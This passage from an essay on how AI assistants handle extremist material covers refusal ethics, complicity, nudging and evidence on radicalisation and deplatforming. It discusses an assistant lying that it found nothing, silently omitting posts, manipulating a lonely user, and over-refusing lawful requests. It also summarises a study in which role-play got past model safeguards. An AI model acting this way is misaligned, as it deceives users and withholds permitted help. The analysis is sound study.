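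### Whether a refusal interferes with anyone

All of this concerns interference, and a developer can answer that it isn't interfering. Godfrey-Smith would seem to agree, since on that account interference is coercion or constraint, and a baker who declines to make a cake for a gay wedding doesn't interfere with the couple. Spelled out, the developer's argument is:

1. Someone restricts a reader's freedom only by coercing, obstructing or deceiving them.
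2. When an assistant declines a request, the reader remains as free to find the material as before.
3. Nobody has a right to a particular helper's work.
4. So the refusal takes nothing that belonged to the user.
5. A developer that takes nothing from the user needs no special justification.

The account of freedom is reasonable, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism would add the case of withholding information that the person has a right to have. It also matters who decided on the refusal. Mill argues that a ban on selling something is objectionable mainly because it restricts the buyer. Likewise, if a government compels a developer to withhold lawful material, the government interferes with the user, even though the user sees the same message as if the developer had acted freely.

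An open refusal leaves the user as free as before to find the material elsewhere. The user is less free if the assistant pretends that it couldn't find the document, or silently leaves some posts out of a digest, because a subscriber who believes the digest is complete has no reason to look for the missing posts. An assistant that runs the user's browser could also obstruct the user directly by blocking a page.

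Whether someone has a right to a helper's work depends on the helper. For example, the student could bring the same request to a librarian, a bookseller and a paid researcher.

The librarian has a professional duty to help. The American Library Association's *B.1 Core Values, Ethics, and Core Competencies (Old Number 40)* contains a code of ethics under which librarians give "accurate, unbiased, and courteous responses to all requests". They also resist efforts to censor library resources, protect the privacy of what people look up, and don't let personal beliefs interfere with access. The code is a framework and isn't meant to settle particular cases, but a librarian who turned the student away because the manifesto was vile would plainly be breaking it. The duty covers access to existing material, so it doesn't require a librarian to help the propagandist write a leaflet.

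A bookseller has no such duty, but one who sold histories of jihadism to everyone except customers with Muslim names would wrong those customers, even though none of them had a right to the book. So the last step of the developer's argument fails as stated, because a refusal can be unfair without taking anything that belonged to the person refused.

A paid researcher may turn down a job, but once they accept it, they owe the client honest work. A researcher who takes a monthly fee to follow a political movement and then leaves out its ugliest or most persuasive speeches has cheated the client.

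A personal assistant resembles the researcher most closely. The user pays a subscription, relies on the assistant for much of their daily life, and expects general help because the developer advertised it. The user's claim to help therefore depends on what the developer promised. If the published rules exclude recruitment material for violent groups, a propagandist has no claim to it. If the developer offers to monitor any public channel but then refuses to monitor a lawful party's channel, the subscriber has a fair complaint. An assistant also does much of what a librarian does, and some developers talk about access to knowledge as librarians do, but doing similar work doesn't give them a librarian's duties.

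### The objection from scale

Assistants are also harder to leave than bookshops, and Mill's defence of sellers' freedom relied on buyers being equally free to buy elsewhere. A large developer applies one rule to everyone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, refers to "hundreds of millions of users". Librarians misjudge a request in different ways, so a persistent reader eventually finds one who helps, but a model that misjudges a request gives much the same answer to everyone who words it similarly. If the other leading developers have copied the rule, changing assistants won't help either.

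Philosophers have had a similar argument about social media. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free speech, some compare a platform to a newspaper, which may publish what it likes. Matthew Kramer argues instead that the big platforms have become public forums and must be as neutral as a state. Others, taking a middle position, argue that platforms govern their users in some sense and therefore owe them transparency and accountability. That debate is mostly about people who want to post. An assistant's user usually wants to read, so the company doesn't have to protect a speaker's access to an audience, but the reader's interest in making up their own mind is just as strong.

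Most users still have a web browser, so scale matters less than it first appears. The student loses perhaps twenty minutes to a refusal. Someone who depends on an assistant to translate the text loses much more, as does a blind user who relies on it to read pages aloud. The twenty-minute loss will also grow as people get out of the habit of searching for themselves.

Scale also multiplies any harm from helping. Among hundreds of millions of users, a few will be dangerous, and a permissive assistant would help them too. The objection from scale therefore can't show that an assistant should help, only that a large developer can't claim a shopkeeper's freedom to refuse. Scanlon's surviving worry was about the power to decide which political arguments reach people, and a dominant assistant would have some of that power, though it couldn't enforce its decisions with police or prisons. A company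 in that position should at least refuse openly, give its reason, and keep the list of things it refuses short.

OpenAI seems to accept part of this. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company compares AI to basic internet infrastructure and says it therefore imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes they are necessary across the whole range of users.

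### Complicity

Developers have another reason to refuse, which holds even if refusing prevents nothing. People generally shouldn't take part in other people's wrongdoing. If a propagandist asks a human copywriter for a recruitment leaflet, the fact that someone else would write it is not much of an excuse for writing it.

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people answer for a wrong when they intentionally participate in it, even if their part made no difference. Kutz discusses the firebombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that no single crew changed the result. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), put more weight on contribution. They argue that someone can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong without sharing the wrongdoer's aims. In their view, the blame that person deserves depends on how bad the wrong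 is, how much the person contributed and knew, and whether they shared the purpose.

An assistant probably doesn't have purposes in the sense these writers need. The developer has such purposes and decides what the assistant will do and for whom. So it makes sense to ask how much the developer's product contributes to a possible wrong, and whether its work directly serves the wrongful purpose.

| Request | Causal share, if a wrong follows | Shared purpose | Complicity argument for refusing |
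|---|---|---|---|
| Student's summary | Close to none | None | None |
| Subscriber's digest | Small, but repeated daily | None while the digest reports and doesn't promote | Weak |
| Collector's full text or footage | Small if the file is easy to find, larger if it is rare or has practical instructions | None | Weak for most texts, strong for instructions |
| Propagandist's leaflet | Large, since the assistant writes the words | Yes, because recruiting is the whole point of the text | Strong |
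| Aggrieved user's further reading | Small to moderate | None, unless the assistant joins in the admiration | Moderate, and stronger as signs of intent accumulate |

Under Kutz's principle, writing the leaflet is wrong, but there is little reason to object to the digest, since a developer that relays public posts isn't joining the movement. Lepora and Goodin would find slight complicity in the digest if the movement later turned violent, but they accept that contributing to a wrong can be the right choice when enough good comes with it. One of their main cases is the refugee camps around Goma after the Rwandan genocide, where relief supplies also sustained the killers. A service that lets millions of people follow politics, a few of whom are dangerous, is far easier to justify.

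An assistant that remembers its past conversations with the aggrieved user has grounds for suspicion that the request alone wouldn't give it. That added suspicion leaves it with less of an excuse if it helps.

None of this conflicts with Scanlon. A person can believe that no government should ban a manifesto and still refuse to help spread it. The complicity argument concerns the helper's own conduct, and it justifies refusing only where the help contributes to a wrong. Reading isn't usually wrong, so the argument gives little reason to refuse most of the disputed requests.

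### Whose agent the assistant is

Some people think refusal gives outsiders too much say. On the loyal-agent view, a personal assistant should work for its user as a lawyer works for a client. It should be candid with the user and stay within the law, but it shouldn't weigh the user's aims against the public good in every task. People will trust such an assistant with their affairs because it isn't secretly working for someone else. On the rival view, an assistant's actions also affect other people, and it owes them something too.

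*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, written at Google DeepMind, sets out the rival view thoroughly. Alignment is usually seen as a relationship between an AI system and either one person or humanity, but the paper describes a relationship between the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. An assistant goes wrong if it unduly favours any of them to the detriment of another. It could harm society by serving the user, or manipulate the user to serve the developer's goals. So developers shouldn't consider only what users prefer or intend.

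OpenAI's March 2026 statement is closer to the loyal agent. The company says that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Models should follow a "chain of command" of instructions from OpenAI, then from developers who build on its models, then from users, even when people might dislike the result in a particular case. If models chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's idea of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". For example, if a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it without lecturing the user about ethics.

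Cigarettes kill far more people than terrorism does. If an assistant should still help a user found a tobacco company without comment, it is hard to see why it should refuse to summarise the speeches of an unpleasant but lawful party. A defender of refusal could answer that smokers consent to the risk and victims of terrorism don't. That difference is real, but it supports refusing to write the leaflet for a violent group more than it supports refusing to summarise the speeches.

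The two positions are closer than their slogans suggest, because OpenAI also takes third parties into account. It has hard rules that no user can override, including prohibitions on contributing to direct physical harm or breaking the law, and the Model Spec rules out using its models to facilitate terrorism. The disagreement is mainly over whether the developer should settle third parties' claims in a short list of rules written in advance, or the assistant should weigh them in each conversation. For extremist content the list seems better, because careful people disagree about where extremism begins, as the trouble over definitions showed, and users can read and criticise a list but not a judgement made in private.

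But writing the list also means adjudicating morality, though less often. The company's reasons aren't always about users or the public, either. The Model Spec's aims include protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A refusal that only spares the company an embarrassing screenshot favours the developer at the user's expense, which is one of the failures the four-way account is meant to identify.

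### When a nudge respects the user

A nudge seems like an easy compromise because the user can still get everything they asked for. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, argue that options always have to be arranged somehow. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and a digest has to put some post first.

Their defence applies only to nudges towards the person's own goals, such as the savings an employee already wants to make but keeps failing to. The subscriber's goal is to follow the movement, so steering them away from it promotes somebody else's goal. That may still be acceptable, as a charity's photographs of hungry children can be, but the developer can no longer say that it is just helping users get what they want.

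Secrecy is another problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism describes an office where someone hung a picture of a pair of eyes above the coffee pot. More people paid for their coffee, though most hadn't noticed the picture or hadn't connected it with paying. According to the entry, a nudge limits someone's autonomy if, on learning of it, they would reject its influence and it would stop working. Many nudges don't limit autonomy by this test. In a study of end-of-life care, for example, a default choice had as much effect after people were told that researchers had chosen it because defaults usually work.

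The test sorts an assistant's options fairly well. Listing a historian's analysis above the manifesto, with a line explaining why it is there, gives the student something to think about and can still work if the student notices the attempt to influence them. The same is true of a note that an essay's author went on to kill nine people. Putting the dullest posts at the top of the subscriber's digest, in the hope that the subscriber will lose interest, would fail as soon as the subscriber found out. An assistant with memory could do worse. If it knows its user is lonely, it could time its remarks about the movement for late at night, and that would be manipulation even if every remark were true.

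Lying to the user is worse than any of these, and worse than refusing. An assistant that falsely says "I couldn't find that document" leaves the user with a false belief and no reason to object.

Developers shouldn't rely on their own sense of which nudges are manipulative. In experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, people on the left approved of nudges illustrated with liberal aims and objected to the same nudges illustrated with conservative ones, and people on the right did the reverse. A team that finds a movement repellent will tend to see its own steering as helpful context. The team can check for this bias by imagining the same nudge applied to a cause it supports. It can also let users turn the nudges off, and leave them off once users have done so.

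### Minors and users in crisis

Nearly everyone who defends the adult's right to choose makes an exception for children. Mill does so in his bridge example. He also says that anyone who wants to interfere with an adult must justify it, whereas with a child the person who objects to interference must make the case. An assistant may therefore steer children more than adults. It could reasonably give a 14-year-old a summary of a manifesto with firm context and withhold the original, while giving an adult both. OpenAI's rules likewise add safeguards for users under 18.

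Minors still have an interest in learning. Teenagers write essays about terrorism, and they see extremist videos whether or not an assistant will discuss them. Children work out what they think partly by trying out ideas, which is why some philosophers extend free speech to them. The American Library Association's *Library Bill of Rights* (1939), as amended in 2019, gives people of every age a right to privacy in their library use. A flat refusal leaves the 14-year-old with the video and nobody to ask about it. It is usually better for an assistant to explain more to minors and show them less of the extremist material itself.

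Adults in crisis are a separate case because their impairment is temporary. Mill's exception covers people who are delirious or in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevents them from reflecting. Feinberg's sliding standard also supports intervening, since killing is irreversible. One justification is that people who know they are prone to depression would agree in advance to a brief intervention to stop a suicide attempt and find out what was wrong. The same reasoning supports the assistant putting off a request for attackers' writings when the user hasn't slept for days, talks of having nothing to live for, and says that others should suffer too.

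That permission covers only a delay and an offer of human help, and it ends when the person can think clearly again. After that, an adult is free to choose what to read. The permission also depends on signs of crisis, not signs of extremism, and the aggrieved user may be calm, well rested and sincere. If a developer could treat ugly convictions as proof that someone can't think clearly, it could override any adult whose politics it found alarming enough, and soft paternalism would then permit everything that hard paternalism does.

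The case is simpler when users set limits for themselves in advance. Under Feinberg's account of personal sovereignty, people can bind their future selves, as they do in contracts, so an assistant that later enforces such a limit is doing what its user asked.

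## Whether extremist content radicalises those who seek it

According to the influence premise, the harm a refusal could prevent is violence by some of the people who read or watch the material. People who worry about this often claim both that technology leads people to extremist material they weren't looking for and that the material changes people who see it. Anyone who asks an assistant for a manifesto was already looking for one, so the case for refusing depends mostly on whether the material changes people. Researchers have better data on how people find extremist material, mostly from YouTube, and those findings bear on what an assistant suggests without being asked.

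### How people reach extremist videos

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube kept recommending more extreme versions of whatever people were watching, and that it might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". YouTube said that recommendations accounted for 70 per cent of viewing time, which made the idea plausible, but there was little evidence either way.

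*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) was the first large test. The researchers collected more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels, and sorted the political channels into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. The "alt-lite" entertained white-supremacist ideas but rejected the label, and the "alt-right" supported ideas such as a white ethnostate. The researchers followed people who at first commented only on the two milder communities, and treated a later comment on an alt-right video as a sign of radicalisation.

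About 12 per cent of the people who commented only on the milder channels in 2017, and whom the researchers could still trace in 2018, had gone on to comment on an alt-right video. That was more than 60,000 people, though most had left only one or two such comments. About 40 per cent of the people commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had started in the milder communities, compared with no more than 6 per cent who had started on mainstream media channels.

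Comments show that people moved but not why. To test whether recommendations could be the reason, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues simulated a user who clicks on them at random. Starting from an alt-lite channel, this user came across an alt-right channel within five clicks in about 1 in 25 tries when following recommended channels, and about 1 in 2,000 when following recommended videos. These were the recommendations YouTube gives to someone with no viewing history, so the researchers avoided strong claims about the algorithm.

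Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev argued the opposite the same year. They found that the algorithm tended to favour mainstream media over radical or fringe channels, according to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026). But Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) report in *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* that 16 per cent of the recommendation paths Ledwich and Zaitsev mapped led from moderate channels to extreme ones. The two teams disagreed less than it seemed, because an algorithm can steer most viewers towards mainstream news and still contain some paths to extreme channels. Neither team had looked at personalised recommendations, which are the ones people get.

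Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips thought YouTube's recommendation algorithm was getting too much attention. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) summarises their view that YouTube mainly lets publishers of extremist videos reach people who are already radicalised, and that the chance to earn money encourages publishers to make more. If they are right, viewers should mostly arrive on purpose, through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites. Testing this requires records of real people's behaviour.

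Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) had such records for more than 300,000 people. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, summarise where the views of the more radical videos came from. Links from outside YouTube accounted for 36 to 41 per cent, other videos accounted for a similar share, and the rest came from elsewhere on the site. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found little evidence that recommendations drove attention to radical content. But their records didn't show which videos YouTube had recommended, so it's unclear whether the algorithm led people from one video to the next.

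To fill that gap, Chen and colleagues asked 1,181 American adults to install a browser extension that recorded what they watched on YouTube and what the site recommended between July and December 2020. The researchers used experts' lists to identify extremist channels and a milder "alternative" category, in which Joe Rogan's podcast made up a fifth of the viewing time. Only 6 per cent of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6 per cent of all participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent watching these channels. About 85 per cent of extremist views came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel.

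The heavy viewers had also expressed hostile attitudes beforehand. Many participants had answered a 2018 survey measuring hostile sexism, with items such as whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain of discrimination. Chen and colleagues' model predicts that someone with the lowest score would watch extremist channels for about five seconds a week, and someone with the highest score for 51 minutes.

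Chen and colleagues also counted "rabbit hole" events, in which someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel while not subscribed to any channel of that type. Three per cent of participants did this at least once, and 1 per cent ended up on an extremist channel. The researchers acknowledge that this could still be many people on a site of YouTube's size. They add that YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to promote borderline material less, and that the most susceptible users may have subscribed before then. YouTube might also have contributed to the hostility that the 2018 survey measured.

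Browsing records mix the user's choices with the algorithm's. Researchers can separate them with bots, automated browsers that pose as viewers and follow a fixed rule. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 bots, ranging from very left to very right, on 100 videos each, then had each bot accept the next recommended video 20 times. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average slant of the matching videos that the very-right bots watched moved from 0.77 to 0.79. The average for the very-left bots moved by a similarly tiny amount.

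In the same audit, the share of recommendations to "problematic" channels rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and 36 per cent of the bots encountered at least one. But the list of problematic channels included socialists and religious conservatives alongside white nationalists, so these figures are weak evidence about extremism in particular. Haroon and colleagues reported in their 2022 preprint that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content", but in the published version they found no meaningful increase in ideological extremity.

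Results from bots depend heavily on how researchers set them up. Haroon and colleagues detected a right-wing bias in YouTube's recommendations, while *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots and found a left-leaning bias. Each of those bots had a Google account, unlike the bots in Haroon and colleagues' larger audit, and the studies also differed in other ways.

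In a 2024 study, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave bots the viewing histories of real people to make them more realistic. When bots with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting the old history, according to Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. This suggests that people keep seeing extremist videos largely because they keep choosing them.

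Yesilada and Lewandowsky's 2022 *Systematic review* concluded that YouTube's recommendations "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". That is compatible with the later studies, as long as "can" isn't read as "usually do". *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* also treats supply and demand as causes, and stresses that platforms create incentives for producers as well as viewers.

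Most of this evidence concerns the American right on YouTube. *Deradicalizing YouTube* (2022) extended the audits to religiously intolerant videos in Arabic. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* found that bots' feeds leaned Republican, but it examined partisan content, and most partisans aren't extremists. The YouTube percentages may not apply to jihadist material or to other services.

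### Whether watching changes people

To learn how a video affects the person watching it, which bots and browsing records cannot show, researchers need to randomly assign people to different material and compare them afterwards. Liu and colleagues did this in four experiments with 8,883 participants, using their own imitation of YouTube.

In three of the experiments, people watched a starting video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more from lists of real YouTube recommendations. Some people got balanced lists, with two videos from each side, while others got slanted lists, with three from the side they had just watched and one from the other. They watched for about 23 minutes on average.

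The slanted lists changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. On an attitude scale from 0 to 1, almost all the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 in a conservative direction, both on the minimum wage. In the fourth experiment, people who watched increasingly extreme videos changed their opinions no more than people whose videos stayed equally extreme.

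The videos themselves persuaded people a little, although the arrangement of the recommendations made almost no difference. Moderates who started with a conservative video and then got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one.

Findings about minimum-wage videos may not apply to white-nationalist ones. Liu and colleagues considered using white-nationalist and pro-ISIS videos, but decided that the ethical problems were too serious. They also couldn't test months of viewing, or detect effects on a small group of vulnerable people. If one viewer in 10,000 were at risk of turning violent, a sample of 8,883 would probably contain one such person or none, and even a drastic change in that person would barely affect the average.

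The influence premise is only that the content moves "some users", so no finding about its average effect could refute it. But this claim is too weak to justify much. Some readers of almost any political or religious text have probably used it to justify violence, and hardly anyone thinks assistants should refuse to fetch all such texts. To support a refusal, the premise must be that the material has a real effect on a noticeable share of the people who ask for it.

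*What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) reviews the research that comes closest to testing whether extremist content radicalises those who seek it. Only four of the 53 studies it covers were experiments. One of the four used real propaganda, an ISIS video about six minutes long, and most of the others used news stories or political messages. Across the experiments, a single exposure increased support for violence by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.19. The estimate was slightly higher, at 0.13, for people with aggressive personalities.

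Even these small estimates are uncertain. When Wolfowicz and colleagues left out results that came only from regression models, the estimate for a single exposure rose to 0.19. One viewing probably has little effect on most people, but the experiments don't establish what repeated viewing does, and none of them measured violence.

### Why seeking and radicalisation go together

Most of the other studies in the review were surveys. Some measured passive exposure (watching or reading radical content online), while others measured active exposure (seeking it out, posting it or otherwise engaging with it). The table gives the correlations with radicalisation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, with margins of error in brackets.

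| Outcome | Passive exposure | Active exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Support for violence, or willingness to use it | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.29) |
| Violent behaviour for a cause, mostly self-reported | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.33) | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.36) |

This is probably the best evidence for the influence premise. The correlation between radical attitudes and watching television was 0.01, so the kind of content clearly matters. For violent behaviour, the correlations are close to those for some of the most important known risk factors, such as low self-control (0.28) and having delinquent friends (0.30).

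But the behaviour in these surveys was mostly far less serious than terrorism. For passive exposure, the correlation was 0.32 in studies that asked people about their own violence and 0.13 in studies that compared terrorists with other people. The gap could be due to chance, because there were very few studies of either kind.

A more basic problem is that almost all the studies measured exposure and radicalisation at the same time. Wolfowicz and colleagues point out that the results fit three explanations equally well: content may radicalise people, people who are already radical may look for content, or something else, such as thrill-seeking, may lead to both exposure and radicalisation.

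A made-up example shows how selection alone could produce these numbers. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people includes 100 who already support violence for some cause. If 35 of those 100 look for propaganda, and 90 of the other 900 do so out of curiosity or for work, then 28 per cent of the people who look for it support violence, compared with 7 per cent of those who don't. The correlation is about 0.23, almost exactly what the review found for active exposure and radical attitudes, even though the propaganda in this example hasn't changed anybody's mind.

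Selection is a particular concern with active exposure, because people who search for a video, unlike those who come across it by accident, are already interested. In several studies, people who already held radical or violent beliefs were more likely to engage with radical content later. Only two studies in the review followed the same people over time. One of them took account of earlier beliefs and found no relationship between exposure to violence in the media and later radical attitudes.

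The kinds of material people looked for also hint at selection. In two surveys with 2,189 respondents, radical attitudes correlated at 0.31 with looking for information about radical groups, 0.29 with looking for the al-Qaeda magazine *Inspire*, and only 0.16 with looking for beheading videos. Sympathisers would want to know more about a group they admire, while many people watch horrible footage out of morbid curiosity. But two surveys by the same researchers can't settle the matter.

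Extremist content may still harm the people who seek it. Research on violent entertainment suggests a "reinforcing spiral" in which aggressive people choose violent media, which then makes them more aggressive. Wolfowicz and colleagues think something similar may happen with radical content, which could confirm the beliefs of people who are already radical and make them more likely to act. If so, the same survey result would reflect both people's choice of content and its effect on them, and only studies that follow people for months or years could show how much each contributes.

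### When the assistant makes the suggestion

A user who asks an assistant for extremist material is much like the subscribers Chen and colleagues studied, who had already decided what they wanted. The fear that technology draws in people who weren't looking for it is therefore a poor reason to refuse the request.

Research on YouTube's recommendations gives reason to worry about what an assistant offers after it answers a request. Assistants often end an answer by suggesting something else, such as a list of similar channels or a search for the author's other writings. An assistant that does this is acting as a recommender, as YouTube does. When people in Chen and colleagues' study were watching an extremist video, 41 per cent of the recommendations beside it led to other extremist videos. An assistant designed to be helpful could easily make similar suggestions, because people usually want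 more of what they asked for.

An assistant's suggestions might also influence people more than YouTube's do. YouTube typically showed about 20 recommendations beside each video, and participants in Chen and colleagues' study rarely followed one to an extremist channel unless they already watched such channels. An assistant might offer one or two suggestions, each with a reason tailored to the user.

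If a user tells an unattended agent to monitor a movement, the agent decides which links to follow and which channels to add, and it may not ask the user first. In that respect it is more like the bots in Haroon and colleagues' audit, which accepted every recommendation, than like a person, who ignores most of them. Those bots may be decent models of agents, even though critics can fairly call them unrealistic as models of human viewers.

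*Large Language Models May Promote Radicalization via Exposure to Extremist Content* provides some direct evidence that language models make such connections. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to summarise fairly innocuous material about "tradwives", an online community of women who promote traditional roles for wives. They varied the wording of the requests across multi-turn conversations, with a sample of 896. Harmless requests could get past the models' safeguards and produce potentially radicalising content and connections, especially when the researchers used role-play or had the model look up documents before answering. The European Commission's *TAMS Conf 2026* (2026), a listing for a video about the research, adds that some of the extremist narratives were linked to violent organisations.

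The experiment recorded the models' output but not its effect on people. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so newer models may do better or worse. Even so, the finding is more troubling than an assistant summarising a manifesto on request, because these requests weren't about extremism. A rule that only covers when to refuse requests for extremist material would not address this problem.

As a sensible precaution, the assistant can provide the lawful material the user asked for without volunteering more of the same. The user loses very little, since they can always ask for more. Justifying this precaution also takes much weaker evidence than justifying a refusal, because nobody has a strong claim to suggestions they didn't request.

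One objection is that an assistant quietly takes sides if it suggests further reading about every movement except the ones its developer dislikes. The developer can avoid this by having the assistant recommend any political movement's channels only when the user asks. Similarly, agents should monitor the sources the user chose and check with the user before adding others.

### How far the premise holds for the five requests

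The premise is weakest for the student, who has a reason other than sympathy to read the manifesto and will probably read a summary once. The experiments on single exposures are a reasonable match for this case, and the effects in them were close to zero.

The risk of radicalising a collector depends largely on who the collector is. An archivist or a journalist is in roughly the same position as the student. A fan who wants the full text probably admires the attacker already, and the surveys can't show whether owning the document would strengthen that admiration. Any weapons instructions are a separate danger, because they could help someone carry out an attack without changing that person's views.

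The subscriber sympathised with the movement before requesting the digest, so the digest can't have caused that sympathy. But a daily digest means months of exposure, which the experiments didn't test, and it might well strengthen the subscriber's existing beliefs. If the movement is lawful, firmer opinions are a more likely result than violence. This case therefore gives the premise little support, unless the movement starts to endorse violence or the assistant adds harsher channels unasked.

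The propagandist's leaflet is for other people, many of whom won't have gone looking for it. Selection is therefore a less convincing explanation for any radicalisation among them, and the figures for passive exposure are more relevant, though they still don't prove causation. Most people who see a recruitment leaflet presumably throw it away, but a violent group needs only a few recruits. The premise that extremist content radicalises people is plausible for the leaflet, and the complicity argument against writing it doesn't depend on that premise.

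The premise is most plausible for the aggrieved user, who seems to be in the kind of reinforcing spiral that Wolfowicz and colleagues describe. Reading more of the attackers' writing could radicalise the user further, or it could make no difference if the user's mind is already made up. Existing studies don't show which is more likely. A developer has good reason to be concerned, mainly because of how the user has changed over several weeks and much less because of the particular text the user wants next.

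## Whether withholding content works

Even if reading more of the attackers' writing would push the aggrieved user further, refusing to fetch it helps only if the user then reads less of it. That is the first half of the effectiveness premise, and the second is that reading less makes violence less likely. There seems to be no study of what people do after an assistant refuses a request, so the nearest evidence comes from deplatforming, in which an online service removes accounts, groups or whole communities. Critics say deplatforming mainly causes displacement, as users and their material move to another service.

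The two sides often measure different effects of a ban, and a ban can succeed by one measure while failing by another. It can shrink a movement's total audience, calm or inflame the people who stay on the service, make the people who leave more extreme, or change how much violence happens offline.

### How much of the audience survives

Banned groups tend to lose followers. *Banned* (Mitts, 2021) gives the example of Britain First, a hate group that had more than 1.8 million Facebook followers before the company removed it in 2018. The group moved to Gab and Telegram, which have looser rules, but couldn't attract as many followers there. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) reports that banned influencers also lose attention across the internet, not only on the service that banned them.

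Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two Reddit communities that set up their own websites. One was r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters that critics called racist and Islamophobic, where Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. The other was r/Incels, a forum for "involuntary celibates" with links to several mass murderers, which Reddit banned in November 2017. The researchers looked for a sudden break in activity trends when each community moved. They estimate that daily posts fell by 55 per cent of their earlier average for r/The_Donald and 73 per cent for r/Incels. Fewer newcomers joined, too.

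Those percentages measure the drop at the time of the move. The totals for the 120 days before and after are less encouraging.

| Community | People posting before | People posting after | Posts before | Posts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 80,002 | 38,510 | 2.95 million | 2.67 million |
| r/Incels | 18,088 | 2,270 | 358,000 | 411,000 |

The comparison is rough, because the Reddit data have gaps and the protests after George Floyd's killing probably raised the later total for r/The_Donald. r/Incels had also been growing quickly and might have grown much more without the ban. Still, about half of one community and seven-eighths of the other stopped posting, while the people who remained wrote roughly as much as everyone had before.

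This happened mainly because the members who moved were already the keenest. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found 8,651 usernames that appeared on both r/The_Donald and its new site. On Reddit, these users had posted more than three times as much as the average member, and most posted less after the move.

Counting posts misses people who only read, which is what most of an assistant's users want to do. The later paper *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) therefore counted visits. Parler was a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and it stayed offline until 25 February. The market research company Nielsen was already paying panels of Americans to let it record their browsing. The researchers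 compared 344 Parler users from these panels with 652 similar panelists who used other fringe sites.

The chance that a Parler user visited Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 on phones. Their chance of visiting other fringe sites, such as Gab and Rumble, rose by 10.9 and 15.9 points. The researchers found no significant fall for fringe sites as a whole, including Parler.

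Of these studies, the Parler one most closely resembles the situation of someone who wants extremist material and can't get it from the usual source. However, the shutdown came at a time of exceptional political unrest, the samples were small, and the list of fringe sites included general messaging services such as Telegram, which many people use for nothing extreme.

### People who stay

The most favourable results concern people who remain on the service. In 2015 Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, which ridiculed overweight people, and r/CoonTown, which was violently racist. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues matched about 25,000 members of these forums with other Reddit users who had similar accounts and posted in similar forums that Reddit hadn't banned.

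After Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown, 21 per cent of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting on the site, compared with 10 per cent of matched users in a comparison group. For r/CoonTown the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. Members who stayed posted about as often as expected from the comparison group, but used far fewer hate words. The gap in hate-word use between them and the matched users shrank by 91 per cent for r/fatpeoplehate and 81 per cent for r/CoonTown. Forums that took in the former members didn't become significantly more hateful.

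Chandrasekharan and colleagues built their word lists from the banned forums' own vocabulary, so they would have missed any new slang. With a broader list that included words less closely tied to hate, the gap for r/CoonTown shrank by only 59 per cent. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the behaviour may have moved to other sites. But many members evidently didn't need to post slurs wherever they went, since they mostly stopped once the forum that existed for the purpose was gone.

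Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, found a smaller effect on Facebook. Both worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and had daily records for 26,359 people in the audiences of four hate organisations. In six operations, Facebook removed several hundred core members at once. The dates depended on when investigators finished gathering evidence, so the researchers could compare audiences whose organisation Facebook had already disrupted with audiences whose organisation it had not yet disrupted.

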